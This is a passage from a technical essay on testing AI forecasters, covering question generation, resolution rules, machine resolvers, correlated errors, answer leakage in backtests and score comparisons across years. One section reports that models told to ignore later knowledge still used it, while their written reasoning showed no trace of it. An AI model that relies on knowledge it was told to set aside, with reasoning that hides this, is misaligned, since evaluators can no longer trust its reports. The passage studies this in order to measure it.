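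This ranking is good evidence that scores on the questions reflect forecasting ability and not just noise. If success had been mostly luck, or most of the recorded outcomes had been wrong, the models would probably not have ranked as expected. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 is a fairly clean measure of the difference in their judgement, because both used research gathered by GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Flash used research gathered by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so weaker research may explain part of its lower score.

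The test cannot show that any particular question is sound, or that the questions are important, since a set made up entirely of hockey results might produce the same ranking. It also has no human scores for comparison, so an official cannot judge from 0.134 alone whether to trust Gemini 3 Pro over an experienced analyst. Gemini 3 Pro agents did most of the work of resolving the questions, which could have slightly favoured Gemini's forecasts if it misread the same kinds of evidence when forecasting and when resolving.

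### Newer generators and what lasts

FutureSearch's questions from October 2025 are already becoming unreliable for testing new models. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data run to January 2026, appeared to be using information that wasn't available in October. FutureSearch has since produced the newer set of 2,386 questions, which are asked as of late April and May 2026.

Other groups have reused OpenForesight's method. *QuantSightBench* (2026) keeps the numerical questions that OpenForesight discarded, and has 1,000 of them, about events between September 2025 and January 2026. For *FutureSim*, Goel and colleagues used stronger models and extra filters, and kept only about 3% of their more than 10,000 starting articles. Chandak and colleagues had earlier obtained 207 questions from 500 articles by switching to a better question writer, at about ten times the cost. Better models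 can produce more questions per article, but builders may use them to apply stricter standards instead.

Wang and colleagues released FABench in October 2026. Its question generator combines templates with research agents and takes a past date as input. For scheduled events, such as a GDP release or a company's earnings, an agent finds what was due after that date and a template sets the threshold by a fixed rule. One question is whether the first estimate of British growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the previous quarter. For one-off events, the agent searches news and calendars from before the date. The system also takes questions from Polymarket.

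The first release has 287 questions, all posed as of 1 July 2026. With σ at 0.10, a set this size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.017, so it can distinguish strong forecasters from weak ones but not two good forecasters from each other. Wang and colleagues could enlarge it by running the generator for more dates. An earlier run, for 1 March, produced 232 questions written by agents and 300 from Polymarket.

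A team with few questions can also get more training out of each one. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved, using only the news available at the time. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks, and the model learned more than it did from a single date per event. Repeating events does not help much with testing, because forecasts of the same event are not independent.

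If a generator can produce questions for any past date, the team has less reason to stockpile them before a new model arrives. It could wait for the model, look up its knowledge cutoff, and generate questions from the months after that date. But the outcomes would already be public when the generator runs, a problem the team can avoid by writing questions before the events. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some questions in their first release were written with the outcomes visible, and that the release needed manual steps. A stronger generator could make the problem worse, because its training data may include the events it is writing about.

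The pipeline should outlast any set of questions, since a team can rerun it with a better model. But Bosse and colleagues have published their prompts, and another team could probably adapt them in a few days. The human ratings would take longer to replace. A few hundred questions that experienced forecasters have accepted or rejected, with reasons, would let a team check whether the next model writes better questions or just grades them more generously. Those ratings stay useful after the answers are known, because the quality of a question doesn't depend on its outcome.

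## Writing resolution criteria and resolving questions by machine

Bosse and colleagues found that a careful person with AI assistance needed an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question after its deadline, and up to 55 minutes for the hardest. At that average, their 1,499 questions would take about 325 hours, or eight working weeks. AI agents can do most of this work, but they make mistakes when the rules are vague or the evidence is hard to find, and each wrong resolution lowers the scores of good forecasters.

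### From a vague question to a usable one

Suppose an adviser asks in December 2026, "Will unemployment in the United States get bad next year?" Two people could follow the news all year and still disagree about the answer.

"Will US unemployment reach 5% in 2027?" is better but still ambiguous. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes more than one measure of unemployment, with and without seasonal adjustment. A rate of 4.96% may or may not count as 5%. The December 2027 figure will come out in January 2028, so "in 2027" could refer to the month measured or the month of publication. The bureau also revises its seasonally adjusted rates every year, so a month's rate could first be published as 5.0% and later revised to 4.9%.

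Two strangers should be able to agree on this version:

> Will the US unemployment rate be 5.0% or higher for at least one month from January to June 2027?
>
> The rate is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' seasonally adjusted U-3 figure, to one decimal place, as first published in the bureau's monthly Employment Situation report. Later revisions do not count. Only reports published before 00:00 UTC on 1 August 2027 count. If another agency takes over the report, its figures count instead. If no rate is published for some months, the other months decide the answer. If rates are published for fewer than four of the six months, the organiser will annul the question, whatever those rates are.

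The rule about missing months covers cases like the US government shutdown in autumn 2025, which halted data collection and made one of Bosse and colleagues' questions impossible to resolve. Without the words "whatever those rates are", if most of the data were missing, a single high figure could still resolve the question as yes, while low figures would lead to annulment. Metaculus warns that questions with no clear way to resolve as no create bad incentives, because forecasters can lean towards yes at little risk.

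Many important questions have no official statistic to settle them. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend imagining a clairvoyant and asking whether that person could say definitively that the event happened. "Will these two countries be at war?" fails this test because modern governments seldom declare war. Bosse and colleagues' instructions to their question-writing agents suggest a proxy, such as whether either country will fire more than 10 missiles at the other within 24 hours. "Missile" is much easier to define than "war", though this proxy would not count a naval blockade.

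A question's headline also has to match its detailed rules. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a question about debt on Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market, where the headline and rules didn't match and many traders lost real money.

### Four kinds of ambiguity

The most familiar disputes are about what a term means. In 2025, Polymarket users bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. According to DL News, one side argued that the rules depended on what the media called the outfit, and that the media widely called it a suit. The other side argued that it wasn't a suit. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first resolved as yes,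 then flipped to no after nine days of disputes, by which time bets had reached $242 million. A similar outfit had already caused the same problem in May, so the organisers had good reason to define "suit" more carefully.

Other disputes concern the source. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* includes "Megaquake before August?", which was hard to resolve because the US Geological Survey revises its earthquake figures. Markets on NASCAR motor races have a similar problem because preliminary results come out before official ones. The question writer can prevent both disputes by stating whether the first or the final figure counts.

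A question about timing can be unclear about when its period starts as well as when it ends. Metaculus asked whether Facebook would add a feature before 2026 to explain its news feed recommendations. Facebook had already done so before the question opened, which the question's author didn't know, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous. Bosse and colleagues told their agents to give every question a start date, which makes clear that earlier events don't count.

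Finally, something may happen that the question's writer did not foresee. Kalshi's market on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl seemed clear until the rapper Cardi B appeared in the halftime show and danced without visibly singing. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* reports that $47.3 million was traded on that market. Kalshi declared the case ambiguous and paid out at the last prices before it paused trading, which were 26 cents per "yes" share and 74 cents per "no" share. Polymarket settled its own market as "yes", according to Briefly's *'CFTC complaint filed' over Kalshi Cardi B Super Bowl decision*.

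Careful wording can't prevent every dispute. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four models the rules of 549 disputed Polymarket events and 549 undisputed ones. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified 57% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Disputes seem to arise largely from conflicting reports and late confirmation, which nobody can foresee from the rules. An automatic check for ambiguity is still worth running, but a team should expect disputes over some of the questions that pass it.

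### How the platforms settle disputes

Metaculus leaves resolution to its administrators, who can resolve a yes-or-no question as yes, no, ambiguous or annulled. "Ambiguous" means that nobody can establish what happened, while "annulled" means that the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Neither resolution counts towards anyone's score. Administrators can also clarify a question while it is open, replace a source that has disappeared, and correct a wrong resolution. For a few very important questions, Metaculus names a person or group in advance to decide the answer.

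Kalshi's staff check outcomes against a source that the contract names, and a committee reviews ambiguous cases. One of Kalshi's contracts uses whatever the source shows at 10:00 Eastern Time on the expiration date. For some election contracts, Kalshi added a rule to wait 48 hours after news networks declare a winner, in case one of them retracts its call. *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*, an article in the newsletter Event Horizon, describes markets on American football teams' wins that Kalshi had settled wrongly. Kalshi first refunded what the traders had paid and later gave the winners the full $1 per share.

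Polymarket relies on an outside system called UMA:

1. Somebody proposes an answer and puts down a deposit.
2. Other people have between two hours and two days to challenge it. If nobody does, the answer stands.
3. If a dispute continues, holders of UMA's digital token vote on the answer over two to four days. Those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens.

Wen and colleagues found that only 558 of 140,582 Polymarket events (0.4%) were disputed, although these accounted for about $972 million in trading. An obvious weakness of the voting is that people with more tokens have more votes. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* describes a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with President Trump. The market resolved as yes after one large token holder cast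 many votes for yes, although the two sides had reached no agreement.

A team that takes its outcomes from these markets will copy such decisions into its own records. Tests of AI resolvers have the same problem. When Wen and colleagues had models with web search judge 259 disputed markets, the best three matched UMA's final answers 88% to 90% of the time. These models can predict the vote fairly well, but the vote may have been wrong.

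### Three agents and a tiebreaker

Bosse and colleagues resolved their questions in January 2026 with three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent, two with the same prompt and one with a different prompt. They told each agent to read the rules literally, search hard for the named source and list every search it made. Each also had to write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question and was looking for loopholes, and point out the argument's weakest step.

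The three agents agreed on all but 131 of the 1,499 questions. For those 131, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as a tiebreaker. When there was a majority among the Gemini agents, it agreed with them 74% of the time. The final answers were 436 yes, 1,058 no and 5 annulled.

An expert forecaster then carefully resolved a random sample of 100 questions and found four errors. The system had recorded one no as a yes and one yes as a no, and had answered two questions that it should have annulled. To estimate the error rate, Bosse and colleagues started by assuming that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. With four errors in 100, this gives an estimate of (4 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 4.9%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 9.8%.

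The expert thought three of the 100 questions needed annulment. The same method gives an annulment rate of about 3.9% for the whole set, compared with about 8% historically at Metaculus. The 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rates could be the same. Bosse and colleagues' questions also covered less than three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which leaves more time for events to invalidate their assumptions.

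For comparison, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-4o, resolved 89.3% of a set of Polymarket questions correctly, including 99.7% of those on sports. Answers that people submitted to UMA were correct 98.2% of the time. These figures come from different questions, but they suggest that machine resolution has improved a lot and that careful people were still better in early 2026.

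### Why the resolver rarely annuls

The Gemini agents would have annulled no questions. All five annulments came from Opus, which was given only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. If the two missed annulments in the expert's sample are typical, about 30 questions in the full set were resolved yes or no when they should have been annulled.

This is partly because Gemini often accepted a search result without checking whether the rules allowed that source. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini looked at the current page, found a "last updated" date within that period and gave an answer. Opus either concluded that it couldn't verify when grants had been listed, or found old copies of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public web archive.

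The prompt probably contributed too. The published version allows only yes or no as an answer and mentions annulment just as something to consider when listing weaknesses. A simple improvement would be to add "cannot be resolved" as a third answer and have the agent first state whether the named source published the required data. UMA's AI resolver can already reply that it is too early to tell.

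Some questions are hard to resolve even when the resolver can annul them. Bosse and colleagues asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list under particular orders. The Gemini agents got this wrong because they found no news of it and concluded that it hadn't happened. That reasoning works for an American attack on Greenland, which would be widely reported, but not for entries in a government database. Agents also struggled with search forms, pages that load content only after a click, and long PDFs.

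### What correlated errors do to a majority vote

If three resolvers are each wrong with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong with probability

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

If *q* is 5% and the three resolvers' errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. But if all three always fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, so the extra resolvers don't improve accuracy.

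Real systems can be much closer to the second case. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three models from different companies the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions. Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time.

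One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would exceed 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but all three models answered no because the search had returned only old forecasts and no proof. On another question, about cuts to the health programme Medicaid, the figures supported a yes, but all three models again answered no because no document confirmed that the bill had become law.

Kota also let the models read each other's reasoning and reconsider, and accuracy fell to 76.1%. The models changed a right answer to a wrong one 45 times and a wrong answer to a right one 43 times, so very little of the fall can be due to confident models talking others out of correct answers, which is Kota's explanation. Even on questions where all three models agreed before any discussion, accuracy was only 80.2%, compared with 88.3% for unanimous answers in the ordinary vote. Something else must have differed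 between the two runs, so the result isn't good evidence against debate.

Disagreement is still a useful warning. When Kota's models split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. When they were unanimous with average confidence above 0.91, which happened on nearly half the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. However, 114 of the 203 wrong majority answers were unanimous, so a tiebreaker used only for split decisions, like the one Bosse and colleagues used, would have missed them.

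Using different models should help more than using copies of one model, and changing the prompt may also help a little. Bosse and colleagues' two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while the third agent disagreed with each of them on 100 or more.

### What wrong resolutions do to scores

Let *d* be the distance between a forecast and the true outcome, so that a forecast of 90% for an event that happens has *d* = 0.1. The correct squared error is *d*². If the records show the opposite outcome, the distance becomes 1 − *d* and the squared error becomes (1 − *d*)². When this happens at random to a share *e* of questions, the expected squared error is

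$$(1-e)\,d^2 + e\,(1-d)^2 = d^2 + e\,(1-2d)$$

Averaging over all questions gives

$$\text{expected recorded score} = B + e\,(1-2D)$$

where *B* is the true Brier score and *D* is the average distance. Good forecasters have a small *D*, so errors hurt them the most. The effect is easiest to see with forecasters who always lean the right way and differ only in how confident they are:

| Probability given to what happened | True score | Recorded score with 5% of outcomes reversed |
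|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0100 | 0.0500 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 |
| 98% | 0.0004 | 0.0484 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.0500 |

A perfect forecaster gets the same recorded score as one who says 90%, and one who says 95% gets the best recorded score. Training a model on such outcomes would teach it never to give any answer a probability above 95%.

The damage is smaller on harder questions. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, *D* is on average twice *B*, because an event with probability *p* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*) and an expected distance of 2*p*(1 − *p*). The recorded score is then *B* + *e*(1 − 4*B*), and the gap between two calibrated forecasters shrinks to 1 − 4*e* times its true size. With 5% of outcomes reversed, a true gap of 0.009 appears as 0.0072. If the paired differences vary as much as before, a tester needs about 1,500 questions to detect that gap, instead of 970.

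Only two of the four errors in the expert's sample were reversed outcomes, so *e* is probably nearer 2% for Bosse and colleagues' questions. If Gemini 3 Pro were perfectly calibrated, its recorded score of 0.134 would correspond to a true score of about 0.124. The other models' scores would fall by similar amounts, so the ranking should not change.

The formula assumes that errors are random, but resolvers that treat missing evidence as a no will wrongly resolve more questions to no than to yes. This would favour forecasters who give low probabilities, and a larger sample would not remove the bias. The expert found one error in each direction, far too few to tell whether the Gemini system has this problem.

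### A procedure for resolving questions

1. **Archive the evidence.** Save the named source when the question opens and again at the deadline, since web pages change and the Wayback Machine doesn't copy everything.
2. **Keep the reasons.** Store each agent's answer, sources, searches and stated doubts, including those of agents that the others outvoted.
3. **Audit a random sample by hand.** Send every split decision to a person as well, but the random sample has to include unanimous answers. Checking 100 questions takes about 22 hours. Checking 400 takes about 87 hours and, if 16 are wrong, narrows the 95% interval to roughly 2.5% to 6.5%.
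4. **Re-resolve old questions with newer models.** People need to check only the answers that change. A newer model may have learned the outcome in training, which would spoil a forecasting test but is helpful here. It should still work from the archived evidence when the rules specify a first published figure.
5. **Publish corrections.** Give each version of the answers a number, say what changed and why, and recalculate every forecaster's score from the stored forecasts.

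Most of this can wait for better models, which will make the fourth step cheaper and more accurate, but the archiving can't.

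## Testing forecasters on past events without leaking the answers

Saved evidence lets a team test a forecaster on an event after it has happened. These backtests are popular because they are fast. The questions in FABench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, run for up to six months, with a median of about two. Once the outcomes were known, the system produced 584 forecasts in six hours. At that speed, a developer could compare five prompts by the next day instead of waiting months.

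The danger is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches a forecaster that shouldn't have it. Leakage usually makes a forecaster look better than it is, often without leaving any sign in its written reasoning.

### How the answers get in

Answers can leak through the model's training data. A stated knowledge cutoff is guidance for users and doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) reports a test of a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, the model did not identify a meeting. When told its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, because the press had discussed a November visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, although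 companies can still add later facts to the system prompt.

Search is a much bigger problem. Many backtests have relied on search engines' date filters to exclude later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They set Google's filter to the day each question opened, but for 41% of the questions, at least one page still revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%. On 93 questions from 2025, an open model from OpenAI had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages, hardly better than always saying 50%. It scored 0.108 when it read the pages with serious leaks, which averaged fewer than five per question.

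One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database from 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also leak an answer by omission, as when a CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

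Even if researchers delete every page with later facts, the order of the search results can still reflect later events, because today's search engine chooses it. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics. Few people would have linked that date with politics before the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

People who know the outcome can also leak it through their choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues cite a question, generated from a news report, that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand: whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Selecting from questions that people did ask at the time can also leak the outcome. According to Wang and colleagues, *Hindcast* (2026), which tests forecasters with old Reddit posts, includes only markets where the posts strongly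 supported the side that later won. A forecaster that relies on Reddit posts will therefore do better on this test than at predicting real future events.

Finally, a question's inclusion in a backtest can reveal its answer. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A forecaster that sees this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that it has already resolved. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another were trivial for the same reason. Evaluators can avoid this by using only questions for which either answer could have been established by the date of the test.

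### Telling a model to forget

If a prompt could make a model ignore what it knows, developers could test the model on decades of past events. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, telling nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 to answer 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and 276 after the latest. If the instruction had worked, the models should have scored about equally well on both groups.

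The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups. The remaining gap averaged about 0.07 in Brier score, more than four times the 0.015 difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the tests by Bosse and colleagues. A backtest with that much leakage could easily rank two models in the wrong order.

Sometimes a model openly ignored the instruction. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and cited ratification by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments. But when Li and colleagues had models reason step by step under the instruction, more than 98% of the explanations contained no later facts, and the gap remained. Models trained specially to reason mentioned later facts least often, yet had a larger gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067). Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check for leakage.

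Two checks suggest that the later questions were not simply harder. Early forecasts by Metaculus users scored almost the same on both groups, 0.232 on the older and 0.243 on the newer. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data reached about the end of that quarter, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was in September, scored 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on questions that neither could have known about. Anyone with a backtest can run a similar check by plotting scores against resolution dates and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at the model's cutoff.

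How much this matters depends on the subject. Li and colleagues found a gap of 0.111 on geopolitical questions but only 0.010 on business ones, perhaps because models memorize heavily reported events better. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that larger open models had memorized past outcomes, but this did not measurably improve their estimates of economic growth. With only 50 quarters of data, the test could not reliably detect improvements smaller than about 9% to 13%.

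### Storing evidence while the question is open

The simplest way to protect against leaks from search is to do the research before the event and save it. Bosse and colleagues split forecasting into a research stage and a prediction stage, so they could have Gemini 3 Pro forecast from research they had stored before its release. They told each model that today's date was the date of the research. They could also try new prompts on the stored research without any question expiring in the meantime.

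This design tests how well a model judges evidence but not how well it finds it. Gemini 3 Pro worked from GPT-5's research, so it could not search for anything GPT-5 had missed. Wang and colleagues' results suggest this is a serious limitation. Across eight models, the improvement from research correlated strongly with the number of pages a model read (rank correlation 0.83) and only weakly with its accuracy without sources (0.24). Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without sources, but it read less than one page per question, and three other models overtook it once all could do research. A ranking based on shared notes may therefore differ from a ranking of complete forecasting systems.

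*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) stores search results instead of finished notes. Starting in September 2026, Tao and colleagues ran searches on 150 open prediction-market questions through four commercial services every two days and collected 131,000 results. Models can later read these results in order and update their forecasts as they go. To check whether searching in advance was necessary, Tao and colleagues repeated some of the searches for 60 questions after the markets had settled. Even with a date filter, results from one service, Exa, practically revealed the outcome of 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.080 with those results and 0.224 with results that another service, Tavily, had returned before the events.

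The choice of search service also had a large effect on the recorded evidence. Switching services changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the four main models differed by only 0.027 when they used the same service. One weak service accounted for most of the 0.043 change, but recording results from only one service is still risky. Where models did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to missed public information as to misreading. The model that made this diagnosis had access to the outcomes, so it may have overestimated how easy the missing facts were to find. A new model still cannot run its own searches in ForecastGym, and testing a new search strategy means collecting results again.

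Bench to the Future, FutureSearch's benchmark, gives models more freedom by letting them search thousands of pages per question, saved while the question was open. But Google's current search engine ranks the results before the software removes unsaved pages. FutureSearch acknowledges that saved pages that became important because of later events can therefore rise to the top.

### News archives and screened web pages

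Unlike all these collections, a general news archive does not require someone to choose the questions in advance. Chandak and colleagues, who built OpenForesight, gave their models passages from stored news articles. Wang and colleagues use CC-News, a public, continuously updated collection of pages from news sites. Their archive for 1 July 2026 holds about 20 million English pages saved over the previous ten months, plus old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. Its search function matches and ranks pages using only text from before that date, so later events do not affect the order.

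The archive alone provided most of the benefit of research. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score improved from about 0.209 without sources to 0.180 with the archive, and to 0.173 when the model could also read live web pages that had passed a check. The archive was weakest on technology, health and culture, where the best evidence is often on a company's or regulator's website.

In Wang and colleagues' system, a reviewing model cleans each live page and decides whether the remaining text was public before the forecast date, without being given the question or the answer. Agentic Time Machine, a rival system, gives its filter the answer, and the filter once withheld an award prediction published two days before the announcement because the prediction was right. Wang and colleagues' reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A second review of 3,087 pages, with more reasoning effort, found later information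 in only 14 that had passed the first. All the reviewing cost about $1,200, which a small team could afford.

| What the team saves | What a later model can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research notes | Judge the same evidence | Cannot test the model's own research |
| Search results, recorded repeatedly | Update its forecast as evidence arrives | No new searches |
| Thousands of pages per question | Search and read for itself | Needs planning in advance, and ranking may leak |
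| A general news archive | Research questions that nobody planned | Misses much outside the news |
| An archive plus screened web pages | Research most widely | Reviewers make some mistakes |

None of these methods helps if the model learned the outcome in training.

### Models trained only on older text

A model trained only on text from before a fixed date would solve that problem. Researchers have built several, but these models are far weaker than the ones people want to use for forecasting.

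Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters and released a version with a cutoff at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2024 version averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common sense and language comprehension. Google's Gemma 3 scored 69.2% at the same size and 58.5% at a quarter of the size. Both sizes are tiny compared with leading models. These results are less encouraging than the researchers' claim that a strict cutoff reduces performance very little. Their model can also take in only about 1,500 words at a time, too few for the research behind a serious forecast.

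Earlier cutoffs leave more history to test on but much less text to train on. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Poor scans are a major obstacle, and a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Some later text also got past the filters, so the model contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. As of April 2026, Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model that summer at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

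Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took greater care to keep modern language out of the later stages of training. Their model correctly answered 27.9% of a set of difficult school science questions, compared with about 25% for guessing, 35.6% for Talkie and 51.6% for a modern model with 4 billion parameters.

For now, these models are mainly useful for studying leakage. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a test in which models used headlines to predict stock returns. Using the previous year's version of DatedGPT for each year's headlines produced a portfolio with a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 3.20, while using the newest version for all the years produced a ratio of 3.65. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) describes pairs of models that are identical except for leaks planted in one of them. The apparent gain in accuracy grew steadily with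 the amount planted, so researchers can use such pairs to check methods of measuring leakage. Dated models might also help to rank pages in an archive, since Paleka and colleagues suggest searching with older models that have no information about later events.

### Two claims to match the best humans

In 2024, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety published a report called *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. They based this claim on a backtest that used dated web searches and a filter to discard articles that obviously contained later information. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a filter misses some leaks. It can also help the forecaster by removing misleading evidence. If an article originally pointed to the wrong answer and its publisher later corrected it, the filter discards the whole article, including the part that would have misled a forecaster at the time.

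El Lahib and colleagues' audit makes the claim of superhuman forecasting harder to accept, because it shows how often date filters let answers through. The audit didn't include Phan and colleagues' extra filter, so it can't show how much of their system's accuracy came from leaks. But the claim needed stronger evidence than this backtest could provide.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system as indistinguishable from superforecasters. This claim also relied on backtesting, with resolved questions from ForecastBench, but the developers studied leaks in their search results and tried to reduce them. Even a low leakage rate can matter. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which tests another system on ForecastBench questions, estimates that about 1.5% of search results still leaked after four layers of protection. If a forecaster read 40 results per question and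 leaks occurred independently, 45% of questions would have at least one leak. The real share is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster, and many give only a hint. Still, in El Lahib and colleagues' forecasting test, only about 2.6% of pages revealed the answer, and a model that read just those pages scored 0.129.

Wang and colleagues add that forecasting systems are hard to compare when they are tested with different questions, search tools and protections. They also cite the AIA Forecaster report, which found that giving the market price to a model without search closed about 42% of the gap between it and a model that did its own research. Market prices reflect human forecasts, so a comparison with human forecasters becomes partly circular if a search turns up these prices. Wang and colleagues therefore block 14 prediction-market sites.

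In live tests since then, the best AI forecasters have performed roughly as well as top humans, so the 2025 claim may have been only a little early. A backtest alone could not establish that claim. Backtests are more reliable for choosing between versions of the same system, although a version that searches more will also find more leaked answers.

### How long an archive stays useful

Models now come out only a few months after their training data end. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were both released in September 2026, with stated cutoffs in April and June respectively. On its release day, Opus 5.5 could be backtested cleanly only on events from about the previous three months, which is too short a period to test six-month forecasts fairly. Paleka and colleagues also recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff for safety, which would rule out most or all of that period.

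A fixed archive stops being a fair test for new models once their training data cover its period. It remains useful for testing search software and for comparing older models. An archive that keeps growing supplies new periods to test on. If a model with a December 2026 cutoff comes out next spring, a team can write questions as if it were January and let the model research them in pages that CC-News has already saved. Bench to the Future's method would have required someone to choose the questions and start saving pages in January.

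An easy way to check whether a new model already knows the answers to a question set is to have it answer without any sources. Tao and colleagues did this with GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after their questions had resolved. It scored 0.266, worse than always answering 50%, so it showed no sign of knowing the outcomes.

A small team doesn't need to archive the news, because CC-News already does. It should save what a news archive is likely to miss on the team's subjects, such as regulators' pages, company announcements and data dashboards. It should also record results from at least two search services while its questions are open.

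## Keeping forecasting scores comparable across models and years

The leading models of 2024 and 2026 have mostly forecast different questions, because old question sets stop being fair tests of new models. Measuring how much forecasting has improved therefore requires comparing scores from different question sets, and some sets are much easier than others. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues give the example of two weather forecasters, one predicting rain in Seattle and the other in Phoenix. Timing also matters, since tomorrow's rain is easier to forecast than next week's. A raw Brier score doesn't adjust for how hard the questions are or how far ahead the forecasts are made.

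### Separating the forecaster from the questions

One remedy is difficulty adjustment, which treats each squared error as a sum:

$$b_{ij} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *b*ᵢⱼ is forecaster *i*'s squared error on question *j*, αᵢ is the forecaster's tendency to err, γⱼ is the question's difficulty, and εᵢⱼ is chance. Statisticians call this a two-way fixed effects model and estimate all the α and γ values together by finding those that best fit the recorded errors. To compare two sets of questions, they need some forecasters who answered questions from both.

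In this invented example, an old model answered only the 2024 questions, a new model answered only the 2026 questions, and a linking model answered both:

| | 2024 questions | 2026 questions | Raw average | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.10 | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| New model | – | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Linking model | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The linking model scored 0.10 worse on the 2026 questions, so they were an estimated 0.10 harder. The old model has the best raw score, but subtracting 0.10 from the 2026 scores puts the new model ahead by 0.04.

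This assumes that the linking model forecast equally well in both years. But a model without search gets worse as its knowledge goes out of date. If that explained 0.03 of the decline, the 2026 questions were only 0.07 harder and the new model's real lead is 0.01. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, therefore drops models from its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis of its scores.

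Linking also adds noise. Let σ again be the standard deviation of the paired differences in squared error, and let each round have *n* questions. If the old and new models had answered the same questions, the variance of the measured gap would be σ²/*n*. With a chain of *k* linking models, each of which answered two successive rounds, it is roughly

$$(k+1)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

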